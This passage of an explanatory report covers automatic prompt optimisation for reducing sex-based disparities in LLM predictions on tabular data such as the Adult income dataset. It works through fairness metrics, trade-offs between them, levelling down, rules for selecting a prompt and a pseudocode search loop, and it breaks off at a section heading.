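# Using LLM-generated feedback in automatic prompt optimisation to reduce group disparities in model predictions

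## Group disparities in predictions made by prompting

A large language model can classify cases without being trained for the task. A prompt describes a case and asks the model to choose between two labels, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or default, or whether a comment is toxic or harmless. These predictions often favour one demographic group over another, and the size of the disparity depends on the prompt's wording. Automatic prompt optimisation uses software to choose that wording. In the version discussed here, a language model receives the results for each group, criticises the current instruction and writes a new one, and the cycle repeats many times. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee et al., 2024) is the most direct test of whether this reduces group disparities, using four datasets about people.

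### One record, one prediction

One of the four is the Adult income dataset, with a row for each of 48,842 people. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced it to the US Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Take one man from the table. He is 38 and divorced, he finished high school, and he works 40 hours a week in a craft or repair job for a private employer. In the table he is a row of values under column headings. A language model needs text, so Cherepanova and colleagues join each heading to its value and string the pairs together:

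> workclass: Private; hours-per-week: 40; sex: Male; age: 38; occupation: Craft-repair; …

The string continues with capital loss, education, capital gain, marital status and relationship, ten columns in all. Writing a record out as text in this way is usually called serialisation. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same loan applicants in several formats, including bare lists of fields, phrases such as "age is 32" and whole English sentences. The format changed both how well the models predicted and how unequally they treated men and women. Some of the formats closest to natural language raised the performance score but widened the disparity. Comparing two prompts for fairness therefore requires keeping the record format fixed.

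The prompt opens with a task instruction, which tells the model to predict whether the income exceeds 50,000 dollars and describes who tends to earn more (people with degrees, in managerial or specialist jobs, married, working long hours) and who tends to earn less. Cherepanova and colleagues produced this description by clustering training rows into typical cases and having GPT-4 turn the result into a readable paragraph. The record follows the instruction, and then come the two permitted answers and the opening words of a reply, which the model completes. For closed models, the team took the label from the reply, and for the others they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two labels. Both methods turn the man's ten columns into a prediction of 1 (above 50,000 dollars) or 0 (below).

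The *task model* is the model that makes these predictions. Its prompt so far does not address fairness. Cherepanova and colleagues add a sentence that does, the *fairness instruction*, directly after the task instruction, and their search rewrites only this sentence. A search starts from the *seed prompt*, which is the baseline for measuring any gain.

When labelled data is plentiful, a language model is probably the wrong tool for these predictions. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight bias-reducing methods for conventional classifiers with eight for language models, on Adult and two similar tabular datasets. The conventional methods were fairer, and their accuracy was 11.1 per cent higher on average. Cherepanova and colleagues address cases where labels are few or absent, which is where prompting is easiest to justify.

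### Why one prediction cannot show a disparity

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that anti-discrimination law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. The Adult dataset has columns for all three. Cherepanova and colleagues study only sex, which has only two values in the data.

Suppose the task model predicts that the 38-year-old earns less than 50,000 dollars. Whether or not the prediction is right, it cannot show whether the model treats men and women differently as groups. Changing "Male" to "Female" in his record and running the prompt again is a worthwhile test of whether the prediction for this one person depends on that word. But a group disparity is a gap between two rates, and measuring a rate requires many people, while the model receives only one record at a time. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*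 (Atwood et al., 2024) identifies this mismatch as a reason why prompting for group fairness is hard.

Measuring a disparity requires at most three pieces of data for each person: the model's prediction, the person's group and, for some measures, the true outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call measures of this type "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of these three variables, not on how the model arrived at its predictions. The measures are therefore easy to compute, and an auditor can apply them to a closed model. However, two prompts can get the same score for quite different reasons.

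*Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) studies a related problem with a similar name, which arises when users from different groups phrase the same question differently. In this report, the model receives the same prompt for everyone, and the disparity is in how it classifies the people described.

### The measures, worked through on one table

In this invented example, the task model has labelled 100 women and 100 men, and someone has since looked up what they actually earn.

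| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Truly above the line | 20 | 40 |
| … of whom the model predicts "above" | 15 | 30 |
| Truly below the line | 80 | 60 |
| … of whom the model predicts "above" | 8 | 5 |
| All predictions of "above" | 23 | 35 |

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $G$ for the group, with 1 standing for "above the line". The **selection rate** of a group is the share of its members who receive the positive prediction:

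$$SR_g = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)$$

For women this is 23 out of 100, or 0.23. For men it is 0.35.

*Demographic parity* requires these rates to be equal. The **demographic parity ratio** measures how close they come, by dividing the lowest group rate by the highest:

$$DPR = \frac{\min_g SR_g}{\max_g SR_g} = \frac{0.23}{0.35} \approx 0.66$$

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. At 0.66, women in this table get the positive prediction about two-thirds as often as men. The three figures come from a sample, printed by Cherepanova and colleagues, of the feedback that their search passes to the rewriting model. The ratio would still be 0.66 if women had the higher rate, so it helps to give the two rates alongside it. The ratio also ignores true incomes, so it works on data without labels, which is the main reason Cherepanova and colleagues chose it.

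Some authors report the difference between the rates instead, here 0.12. The two measures can rank prompts differently. Rates of 0.02 and 0.03 give nearly the same ratio as the table above but a difference of only 0.01, so a prompt that makes the model give few positive predictions to every group will look better by the difference than by the ratio. Some authors also use a cut-off of 0.8 for the ratio, the "four-fifths rule", which comes from US federal employment law. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide of a widely used software library, warns that the rule has no validity outside that context.

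The remaining measures bring in the true outcome. The true positive rate is the share of real high earners whom the model recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of the others whom it wrongly places above the line:

$$TPR_g = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=g) \qquad FPR_g = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=g)$$

**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires the true positive rate to be the same in every group:

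$$TPR_a = TPR_b \quad \text{for all groups } a, b$$

The model correctly identifies 15 of the 20 women who earn above the income threshold and 30 of the 40 men who do. The true positive rate is 0.75 for both groups, so the predictions satisfy equal opportunity exactly.

**Equalized odds**, from the same authors, is stricter. It adds the same demand for people below the line:

$$TPR_a = TPR_b \quad \text{and} \quad FPR_a = FPR_b \quad \text{for all groups } a, b$$

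The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so requiring equal true positive rates is the same as requiring equal false negative rates. The predictions in the table do not quite satisfy equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 8 out of 80 (0.10) for women and 5 out of 60 (about 0.083) for men. To get a single number, Fairlearn divides the lowest group value by the highest for each of the two rates and keeps the smaller ratio. The ratio is 1 for the true positive rates and 0.83 for the false positive rates, so the equalized odds ratio is 0.83.

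**Worst-group balanced accuracy** answers a different question: how good are the predictions for the group that they serve worst? Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, define it in two steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of a group's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, and the measure is the lowest such value over the groups:

$$BA_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[TPR_g + (1 - FPR_g)\right] \qquad W = \min_g BA_g$$

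The score is (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825 for women and about 0.833 for men. $W$ is the lower of the two, 0.825, so it doesn't measure the gap between them. If the men's score rose to 0.95, the gap would widen but $W$ would stay the same.

Averaging accuracy over positive and negative cases matters a good deal on data like Adult. Ding and colleagues report that the 50,000-dollar line sat at the 89th percentile of income for women in 1994. A program that put every woman below the line would therefore be right nearly nine times in ten, but it would identify none of the women above it, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. They also found that a logistic regression model is more accurate for women (92.7 per cent) than overall (85 per cent), because so few women are above the line. Judged by plain accuracy, the model would appear to serve women better than men.

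The same 200 predictions give a parity ratio of 0.66, satisfy equal opportunity exactly and narrowly miss equalized odds. These results differ because twice as many men as women in the invented table earn above the line, so a model that identifies high earners about equally well in both groups will select more men. To raise the women's selection rate to 0.35, the model would have to label another 12 women as high earners when it has missed only five, so improving one measure would worsen another. The same conflict arises in Adult. The line sat at the 76th percentile of the whole population, so a perfect predictor would select women at less than half the overall rate and fail demographic parity badly.

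The disparities that models show on the real data are of this order or larger. Without any fairness instruction, the five task models that Cherepanova and colleagues ran on Adult had these results:

| Task model | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.36 |

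The most accurate model also makes the most unequal predictions, which is unsurprising given how unequal the true labels are. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the exact ratios can't be assumed to hold for models today. But the ratio probably still varies widely between models, as it did here, where one model's ratio was more than twice another's on the same task with the same sort of prompt.

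### Prompts in words and prompts in numbers

The prompts discussed so far are *written prompts*, which a person can read, object to, edit and paste into a different model. Before a language model processes text, it converts each word or word fragment into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A *soft prompt* is a set of such vectors placed before the input, with values learned directly rather than converted from words. They are learned through gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce an error. Cherepanova and colleagues trained soft prompts of 50 vectors, with a penalty in the training objective for treating the two sexes differently.

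Soft prompt tuning can use the fairness measure, or a smooth approximation of it, to guide every small adjustment directly. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which sellers of closed models don't usually give, and it produces a prompt that nobody can read. A reviewer who wants to know what instructions a soft prompt encodes about women can only infer them from the model's behaviour. Reviewers can at least read and debate a written instruction, though being able to read it doesn't guarantee that they understand why it works.

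### Which data for which job

Searching for a prompt uses data in three roles, and much of the trouble in this field comes from failing to keep them separate. *Search data* are the examples that generate feedback. The task model labels them, and the results or errors guide the next instruction. *Selection data* are used to pick the final prompt from the candidates. *Test data* are used once, after that choice, to report how the prompt performs. Marchenko and Somov keep all their test examples out of search and selection.

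Prompts are selected and evaluated on separate data because a prompt can score well by luck. A search may score a hundred candidate prompts. Even if they were all equally good, some would happen to suit the particular people in the sample, and the search would select one of those. The selected prompt's score on that sample is therefore biased upwards, while its score on fresh data is not.

Small samples make it hard to keep prompt selection separate from testing, and Cherepanova and colleagues did not fully do so. They allowed themselves 50 labelled examples for choosing prompts, in line with their premise that labels are scarce. Women make up 33.1 per cent of the Adult dataset, according to Le Quy and colleagues (2021) in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, so 50 examples would include about 17 women, and changing the prediction for one of them would shift the women's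 selection rate by six percentage points. A parity ratio from such a sample would be nearly useless. They therefore used the 50 examples only to measure accuracy, and measured demographic parity on the test set, both to choose among prompts and to report final results. Their Adult test set has 1,000 people, so each group's selection rate is much steadier. But the parity figures for the winning prompts are likely to be somewhat too favourable, because they come from the same data used to choose those prompts.

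Fairness scores also depend on the make-up of the test data. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies of language models on such tables had often used artificially balanced samples, with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. Balancing could improve the scores by 36.2 to 138.4 per cent compared with samples in natural proportions. The invented table above shows how this could happen. If the same share of women and men were true high earners, most of the gap in selection rates would disappear with no change to the model. To estimate disparities among real applicants, practitioners need test data that resemble those applicants.

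### Why automate the wording

The obvious way to fix an unfair prompt is to add a sentence asking for fairness, and earlier work gave some reason to hope this would be enough. According to Cherepanova and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that reminders such as "it is illegal to discriminate" could make a model less likely to change its answer when only a person's demographic details changed.

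So Cherepanova and colleagues first wrote three fairness instructions by hand and tried each on the Adult data with four models:

- "Ignore sex completely when making predictions"
- "Assign positive label to females and males at the same rate"
- "Assign positive label to females slightly more often than to males"

The team included an instruction to favour women slightly because women were the disadvantaged group. The three instructions raised the parity ratio on some of the four models, but none did so reliably on all of them, and the team concluded that a universal fair instruction is hard to find. Atwood and colleagues similarly found that three "please be fair" sentences left a wide gap in false positives between religious groups in toxicity classification.

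It isn't certain why the sentences fail where they do, but each has a visible weakness. Telling a model to ignore sex may not work because other columns can reveal the protected attribute, a problem Hardt and colleagues describe for classifiers in general. In Adult, the relationship column contains the value "Wife", so a model that disregarded the sex column could still treat wives differently from husbands. Even a model with no information about sex would not produce equal rates, because it would still favour whatever jobs and working hours are more common among men.

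A model cannot follow an instruction to equalise rates between women and men within a single call, because each call contains one person and no tally of earlier predictions. If the instruction helps, it must do so by shifting individual predictions, and the size of that shift cannot be predicted. An instruction to place women above the threshold "slightly more often" has the same problem. Mistral 7B, with a ratio of 0.36, needs a much larger shift than Llama 3 8B, with a ratio of 0.78, but the wording is the same for both, and too large a shift would leave men with the lower rate.

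The wording therefore has to be chosen by trial and error, which means writing a sentence, running it over several hundred records, computing the rates and trying again. This also has to be repeated for each task model, if the results of Marchenko and Somov are typical. They took four prompts that had produced statistically significant gains for the worst-served group on one model and ran them unchanged on two others. None of the gains held on either. A program can make a hundred attempts on one model, far more than the half a dozen a person might have the patience for.

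The automated version is a loop. The task model labels a set of records under the current fairness instruction, and a script computes each group's selection rate. A *rewriting model*, which may be the task model in another role, then receives a *meta-prompt* containing earlier instructions, their scores and a request for a better instruction, and writes a new one. This *candidate* goes back to the task model for scoring. After a set number of rounds (100 in the experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues), the best of the accumulated prompts becomes the final one.

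## Choosing the fairness measure and the rule for picking a prompt

A search of 100 rounds produces about 100 scored prompts. Which one is best depends on the fairness measure and the rule for weighing it against accuracy. The team should choose both before the search starts, because the measure determines what feedback the rewriting model receives. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the scores can also usually find one that favours the prompt they already like.

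### What each measure requires

| Measure | Whose true outcomes it needs |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nobody's |
| Equal opportunity | Everyone's |
| Equalized odds | Everyone's |
| Predictive parity (positive predictions are correct equally often in each group) | Those of people predicted positive |
| Worst-group balanced accuracy | Everyone's |

The right-hand column often determines which measure to use. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. It can check predictive parity from its loan book, since that measure concerns only accepted applicants. It can't compute equalized odds, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. It can compute demographic parity on the day the applications arrive.

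Even when outcomes are recorded, they may be unreliable. If the recorded outcome is a past hiring decision and past managers favoured men, a prompt that reproduces their preferences will score well on equalized odds. Demographic parity avoids this problem, but a model can satisfy it by selecting well-qualified men and randomly selecting the same proportion of women. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes parity as well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

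### Why the measures conflict

If 300 of 1,000 men and 110 of 1,000 women earn above the income threshold, roughly the proportions in Adult, a perfect predictor selects exactly those 410 people. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its parity ratio is 0.11 / 0.30, or about 0.37.

Suppose the target is a ratio of 0.9. Starting from perfect predictions, the only way to reach it is to make wrong ones. If $a$ women wrongly move above the line and $b$ men wrongly move below it, the target requires

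$$\frac{110 + a}{300 - b} \ge 0.9 \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad a + 0.9b \ge 160$$

The solution with the fewest errors is to change the predictions for 160 women to above the line and leave the men's unchanged. Lowering only men's predictions would take 178 errors. Raising the women's predictions reduces accuracy from 100 to 92 per cent and increases their false positive rate to 18 per cent, while the men's stays at zero. Of the 270 women now selected, 110 actually earn above the line.

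The conflict isn't peculiar to these numbers. Write $p_g$ for a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who are truly positive. Its selection rate is $p_g \, TPR_g + (1-p_g) \, FPR_g$. If equalized odds holds, both groups have the same $TPR$ and $FPR$, and the gap between their selection rates is

$$SR_a - SR_b = (p_a - p_b)(TPR - FPR)$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model selects actual positives no more often than actual negatives, in which case its predictions are worthless.

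Equalized odds also conflicts with predictive parity, a fact that became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed how both findings could be true. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and the error rates depend on the base rate through

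$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1 - FNR)$$

where $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and $FNR$ is the false negative rate. If $PPV$ is the same in two groups and $p$ differs, then $FPR$ and $FNR$ cannot both be the same. The exceptions are a predictor that makes no false positives at all and a useless one whose positive predictions are all wrong.

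In the example with 2,000 people, suppose a prompt finds 80 per cent of true high earners of each sex and wrongly selects 10 per cent of the rest. It selects 310 men, 240 of them correctly, and 177 women, 88 of them correctly. Its positive predictions are therefore correct 77 per cent of the time for men and 50 per cent for women. The prompt could match the men's figure while still finding 80 per cent of high-earning women only if it cut the women's false positive rate from 10 per cent to about 3, which would violate equalized odds.

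Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, which matters when a team uses the probability that a model assigns to a label as a risk score. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70 per cent are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
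- *Balance for the positive class*: truly positive people have the same average score in each group.
- *Balance for the negative class*: truly negative people have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, so rewording the prompt cannot remove this limit.

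These results limit where a search can end up, but a badly skewed starting point can still improve on several measures at once. The fairness instructions that Cherepanova and colleagues optimised for demographic parity also raised the equalized odds ratio in eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral 7B on Adult, it rose from 0.43 to 0.77. But for Llama 3 8B on the same dataset, the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.79 while the demographic parity ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.94. A team that cares about error rates should therefore score every candidate prompt on them if it has the labels to do so.

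Some fairness measures may be easier to improve than others. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm to choose how much each training example should count when fitting a conventional classifier. Across eleven datasets, the evolved weights beat the alternatives most often when the target was demographic parity, and less often when it was a measure of false negatives. Weighting training data is very different from optimising prompts, so this result is only a reason to be cautious about assuming that success on parity would carry over to error rates.

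### Levelling down

A search can close a gap in selection rates by raising the lower rate or lowering the higher one, and the parity ratio improves either way. In the earlier invented table, rejecting 12 of the 35 selected men would bring the ratio to 1 without selecting any more women.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term *levelling down* for making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. Their example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Moving some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk" catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk" will close it, but the only effect on health is that more cancers go undetected.

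They trace the problem to the usual way of choosing a model. Selection rates can be equal whether everyone is selected, nobody is, or anything in between. Parity therefore doesn't determine which model to use, so developers choose the most accurate one that is equal enough. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the classifier is least sure, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore usually to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Closing it only by raising the worse-off group's rate would mean overturning predictions that the classifier is more confident about.

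Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced this pattern with Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult dataset. They enforced three fairness measures in turn, and each time one sex gained while the other lost. They concede that this doesn't show whether the losses were avoidable. Some losses are unavoidable. For example, if an employer has a fixed number of places, giving one more to women means giving one fewer to men.

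Image classifiers provide clearer evidence, because the worse-off group often loses too. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Averaged over 13 labels, every method lowered accuracy for the group that the classifier already served worst. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on up to seven image datasets. Of the 90 pairings of method and dataset, 39 left both groups worse off on test data, 29 left both better off, 9 helped the worse-off group at the other's expense, and 13 did the reverse. Many of the differences are below one percentage point, so the exact split is uncertain, but harm to both groups was clearly common.

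None of these experiments involved prompts, but part of the explanation still applies. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a predictor satisfies equalized odds perfectly if it answers at random or gives everyone the same answer. A fairness instruction could therefore score well merely by making the task model's answers more random or more uniform. The results table of Cherepanova and colleagues gives accuracy and two fairness ratios for each winning prompt, but doesn't show whether a ratio rose because the model selected more women or fewer men. Their search computed both selection rates in every round, so reporting them for the seed prompt and the winner would require no extra computation.

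### Four rules applied to five candidates

The five invented prompts below classify the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 300 men and 110 women are high earners. Prompt A is the seed prompt. The number in brackets is how many of the selected people are actually high earners.

| Prompt | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Balanced accuracy, men | Balanced accuracy, women |
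|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 (240) | 100 (66) | 0.896 | 0.32 | 0.850 | 0.781 |
| B | 310 (240) | 177 (88) | 0.880 | 0.57 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| C | 310 (240) | 279 (94) | 0.835 | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.823 |
| D | 110 (105) | 100 (66) | 0.861 | 0.91 | 0.671 | 0.781 |
| E | 315 (231) | 157 (77) | 0.867 | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.805 |

Prompt D is a pure case of levelling down. It treats women exactly as the seed prompt does and selects 200 fewer men.

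**A weighted sum** multiplies accuracy and the parity ratio each by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, D scores highest, at 0.885 against 0.867 for C. D stays ahead until accuracy has about 94 per cent of the weight, and beyond that A scores highest. B never scores highest under any weights, although no other prompt beats it on both measures. A weighted sum can miss good compromises like B when they fall slightly below the straight line between two extremes. The weights are also hard to defend, because there is no natural way to decide how many points of accuracy a point of parity ratio is worth.

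**Accuracy subject to a fairness floor** is easier to explain to a reviewer. The team discards every prompt with a ratio below 0.9 and keeps the most accurate of the rest. C and D meet the floor, and D is again the more accurate, because levelling down adds fewer errors here than raising the women's rate does. A team may find that no prompt meets the floor, so it needs to decide beforehand what to do in that case. Cherepanova and colleagues set a floor of 0.9, but the prompt they report for Mistral 7B on Adult reached only 0.55.

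**The best worst group** rule chooses the prompt with the highest balanced accuracy for whichever group it serves worse. B ranks first, at 0.850, and D ranks last. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging by the worst-served group when the concern is unequal error, since a prompt cannot improve this score by making the better-off group worse off. They warn against using the worst group's true positive rate alone, because a model that selects everybody gets a perfect score. Such a model's balanced accuracy is only 0.5. However, the rule does not directly limit differences in selection rates, and B selects women little more than half as often as men.

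**A choice among Pareto-optimal prompts** starts by discarding every *dominated* candidate, meaning one that some other candidate matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. On accuracy and parity ratio, B dominates E and D dominates C, which leaves A, B and D. This removes C, the only prompt that reaches 0.9 without harming men. Adding worst-group balanced accuracy as a third measure brings C back, so the shortlist depends heavily on which measures are used. Someone still has to choose from the shortlist. Cherepanova and colleagues chose the Pareto-optimal prompt with the best validation accuracy among those that met their floor of 0.9. On this table, their rule would select D.

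Three of the four approaches can thus end in levelling down, which an extra condition prevents. Tan and colleagues use a "no harm" test, in which no group may do worse than it did under the baseline. On balanced accuracy, D and E fail this test, and adding the 0.9 floor leaves only C. On plain accuracy, every alternative to A would fail, because B, C and E all make more errors on women in total, even though they find more of the high earners. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of a maximum gap. If a prompt must find at least 80 per cent of true high earners of each sex, B and C qualify, and B is more accurate.

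The remaining choice between B and C is a decision about values. C comes close to equal selection but makes 90 more errors, nearly all of them false positives for women. Those errors may be acceptable if a positive prediction leads to an interview, but if it leads to a loan that the borrower can't repay, they hurt the women whom equal selection was supposed to help.

### Mixing several prompts

These rules all select a single prompt. In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead select a set of prompts and give each a weight, which can serve as the probability of using that prompt on a given case. Combining prompts that fail different groups is meant to offset their failures.

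Suppose prompt P has an error rate of 0.10 on group 1 and 0.30 on group 2, while prompt Q has 0.25 and 0.15. Used alone, Q has the better worst case, 0.25. If P handles a random share $w$ of the cases and Q handles the rest, the expected error rates are

$$\text{group 1: } 0.25 - 0.15w \qquad \text{group 2: } 0.15 + 0.15w$$

They meet at $w = 1/3$, where both are 0.20. The mixture's worst case is better than that of either prompt.

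With many prompts and groups, the same calculation becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. Let $L_{i,g}$ be the loss of prompt $i$ on group $g$, $w_i$ its weight, $\bar{L}(w)$ the mixture's mean loss over all groups and $\bar{L}_{\text{avg}}$ the mean loss of the single prompt with the best average. The program is

$$\min_{w,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i L_{i,g} \le t \;\text{ for every } g, \quad \bar{L}(w) \le (1+\epsilon)\,\bar{L}_{\text{avg}}, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad w_i \ge 0$$

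The first constraint makes $t$ an upper limit on every group's loss, so minimising $t$ minimises the largest group loss. The second limits how much the mean loss can rise in order to reduce the worst group's loss. Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.005, which allows the mean loss to rise by up to half a per cent. In the example, P and Q have the same mean loss, 0.20, so this constraint has no effect. If Q's losses were each 0.02 higher, the constraint would require at least 95 per cent of the weight to be on P, and group 2's loss would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.29.

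They tested the method on five models' answers to medical and consumer-finance questions. GPT-5.4 wrote 55 *system prompts* (standing instructions that precede the user's question) for each subject. Another model scored the answers for diluted information, completeness and usefulness as a guide to action, with lower scores being better. Each prompt had 72 scores, one for each of these three measures in each of 24 groups of questions. They used 20 underlying questions per subject to set the weights and 40 to test them. The table shows the mean of the worst quarter of the 72 test scores with no added prompt, with the single prompt that had the best average, and with the mixture.

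| Model | Medical: none | Best average | Mixture | Finance: none | Best average | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.412 | 2.081 | 2.077 | 1.629 | 1.390 | 1.383 |
| DeepSeek | 2.361 | 2.134 | 2.073 | 1.715 | 1.407 | 1.383 |
| GLM5 | 2.574 | 2.203 | 2.202 | 1.896 | 1.694 | 1.651 |
| Gemma | 2.678 | 2.286 | 2.283 | 2.369 | 1.987 | 1.916 |
| Llama | 2.942 | 2.773 | 2.759 | 2.794 | 2.740 | 2.683 |

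The mixture lowered this score by 13.2 per cent on average compared with no added prompt, but most of that reduction came from adding a good prompt of any kind. The mixture also beat the single prompt with the best average in all ten settings, though only by 0.05 to 3.6 per cent. The worst of the 72 scores improved in eight settings and got slightly worse in two.

Xu and colleagues also compared the mixture with Prompt Risk Control (Zollo et al., 2024), which uses a calibration sample to find a prompt whose risk stays below a chosen limit with high probability. For this comparison, Xu and colleagues calculated a cautious upper estimate of each prompt's average loss on its worst quarter of responses, adjusted for the number of prompts compared, and chose the prompt with the lowest estimate. This protects against bad responses but doesn't consider whether they are concentrated in one group.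 The mixture did better on the worst quarter of group scores in all ten settings, though Prompt Risk Control had the better overall average for DeepSeek on medical questions.

It is doubtful how far this applies to group disparities, because the 24 groups are mostly ways of phrasing a question, such as English or Chinese, formal or colloquial, direct or confused. None consists of people who share a sex, race or age. Xu and colleagues discuss fairness only for phrasing that suggests low health or financial literacy, since people who write that way may be least able to notice what an answer leaves out. The same mathematics would work for groups defined by sex, race or age. A mixture's selection rate is the weighted average of its prompts' rates, so a parity floor such as "the women's rate must be at least 0.9 times the men's" is one more linear constraint. It is an open empirical question whether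 real candidate prompts differ enough for mixing to help.

With a random mixture, two applicants with identical records may also get different prompts, and one may be accepted and the other refused only because of the draw. This matters more for loans than for answers to questions. Assigning prompts by sex would remove the randomness but would openly treat men and women differently. Running every prompt on every applicant and averaging the probabilities for each label would ensure that identical records always get identical predictions. But a group's error rate would no longer be a weighted average of the separate prompts' error rates, so the weights from the linear program would no longer guarantee the best worst case, even on the data used to set them.

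## Running the search from group scores

A selection rule can only choose among prompts that a search has produced. Cherepanova and colleagues ran their search with three task models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) on each of their four datasets. Their paper was released as a preprint in 2024 and appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in 2025.

### The procedure

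During a search, only the one-sentence fairness instruction changes; the task instruction, record format and two permitted answers stay fixed. If the script scores every candidate on the same records, any change in the selection rates must come from that sentence.

The meta-prompt has four parts:

- The role and the goal. The rewriting model learns that it is a "great and creative instruction generator" and must write one sentence that improves demographic parity between males and females.
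- A worked example. This is the task instruction with a placeholder where the new sentence will go, followed by one person's record and the answer. The printed example is a married 42-year-old woman with a degree and a managerial job, who earns more than 50,000 dollars.
- The request. The rewriting model should interpret the scores, analyse what to change, and then write a short instruction "very different from the previous ones". It puts the new sentence between angle brackets so that a script can extract it.
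- The results. These cover three earlier instructions: the fairest so far and two drawn at random. Each comes with its parity ratio and the selection rate for each sex.

Mistral 7B both writes the instructions and follows them. The calls that rewrite the instructions share no memory with the calls that follow them, so each rewriting call receives only the meta-prompt.

```
Inputs: task instruction T, records X with each person's group,
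        task model f, rewriting model M, number of rounds R = 100

 1  H ← empty history
 2  F ← empty fairness instruction (the seed prompt)
 3  for round = 0, 1, ..., R:
 4      for each record x in X:
 5          prediction[x] ← f(T + F + x + permitted answers)
 6      for each group g:
 7          SR[g] ← share of group g with a positive prediction
 8      DPR ← lowest SR / highest SR
 9      add (F, DPR, SR) to H
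10      if round = R: leave the loop
11      best ← the entry in H with the highest DPR
12      others ← two random entries from the rest of H
13      P ← role and goal + worked example + request
              + instructions and scores of best and others
14      F ← the text between angle brackets in M(P)
15  measure the accuracy of every F in H on 50 labelled records
16  keep the Pareto-optimal entries with DPR of at least 0.9
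17  return the most accurate of these
```

Lines 2 and 4 fill gaps in the published description. Cherepanova and colleagues don't say which instruction starts the search. An empty one is a reasonable guess, because their appendix lists an empty prompt among the candidates for one dataset. They also don't say which records supply the rates in the feedback. The rates most likely come from the test set, but a team repeating the method should use separate search data.

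The loop also has to handle two special cases. If a candidate makes the task model reject everybody, line 8 divides zero by zero. The script should treat that as a failure, not as perfect parity. If no entry reaches 0.9, as happened with Mistral 7B on Adult, line 17 has nothing to return. In that case, Cherepanova and colleagues reported the fairest instruction they had found.

### What the design takes from OPRO

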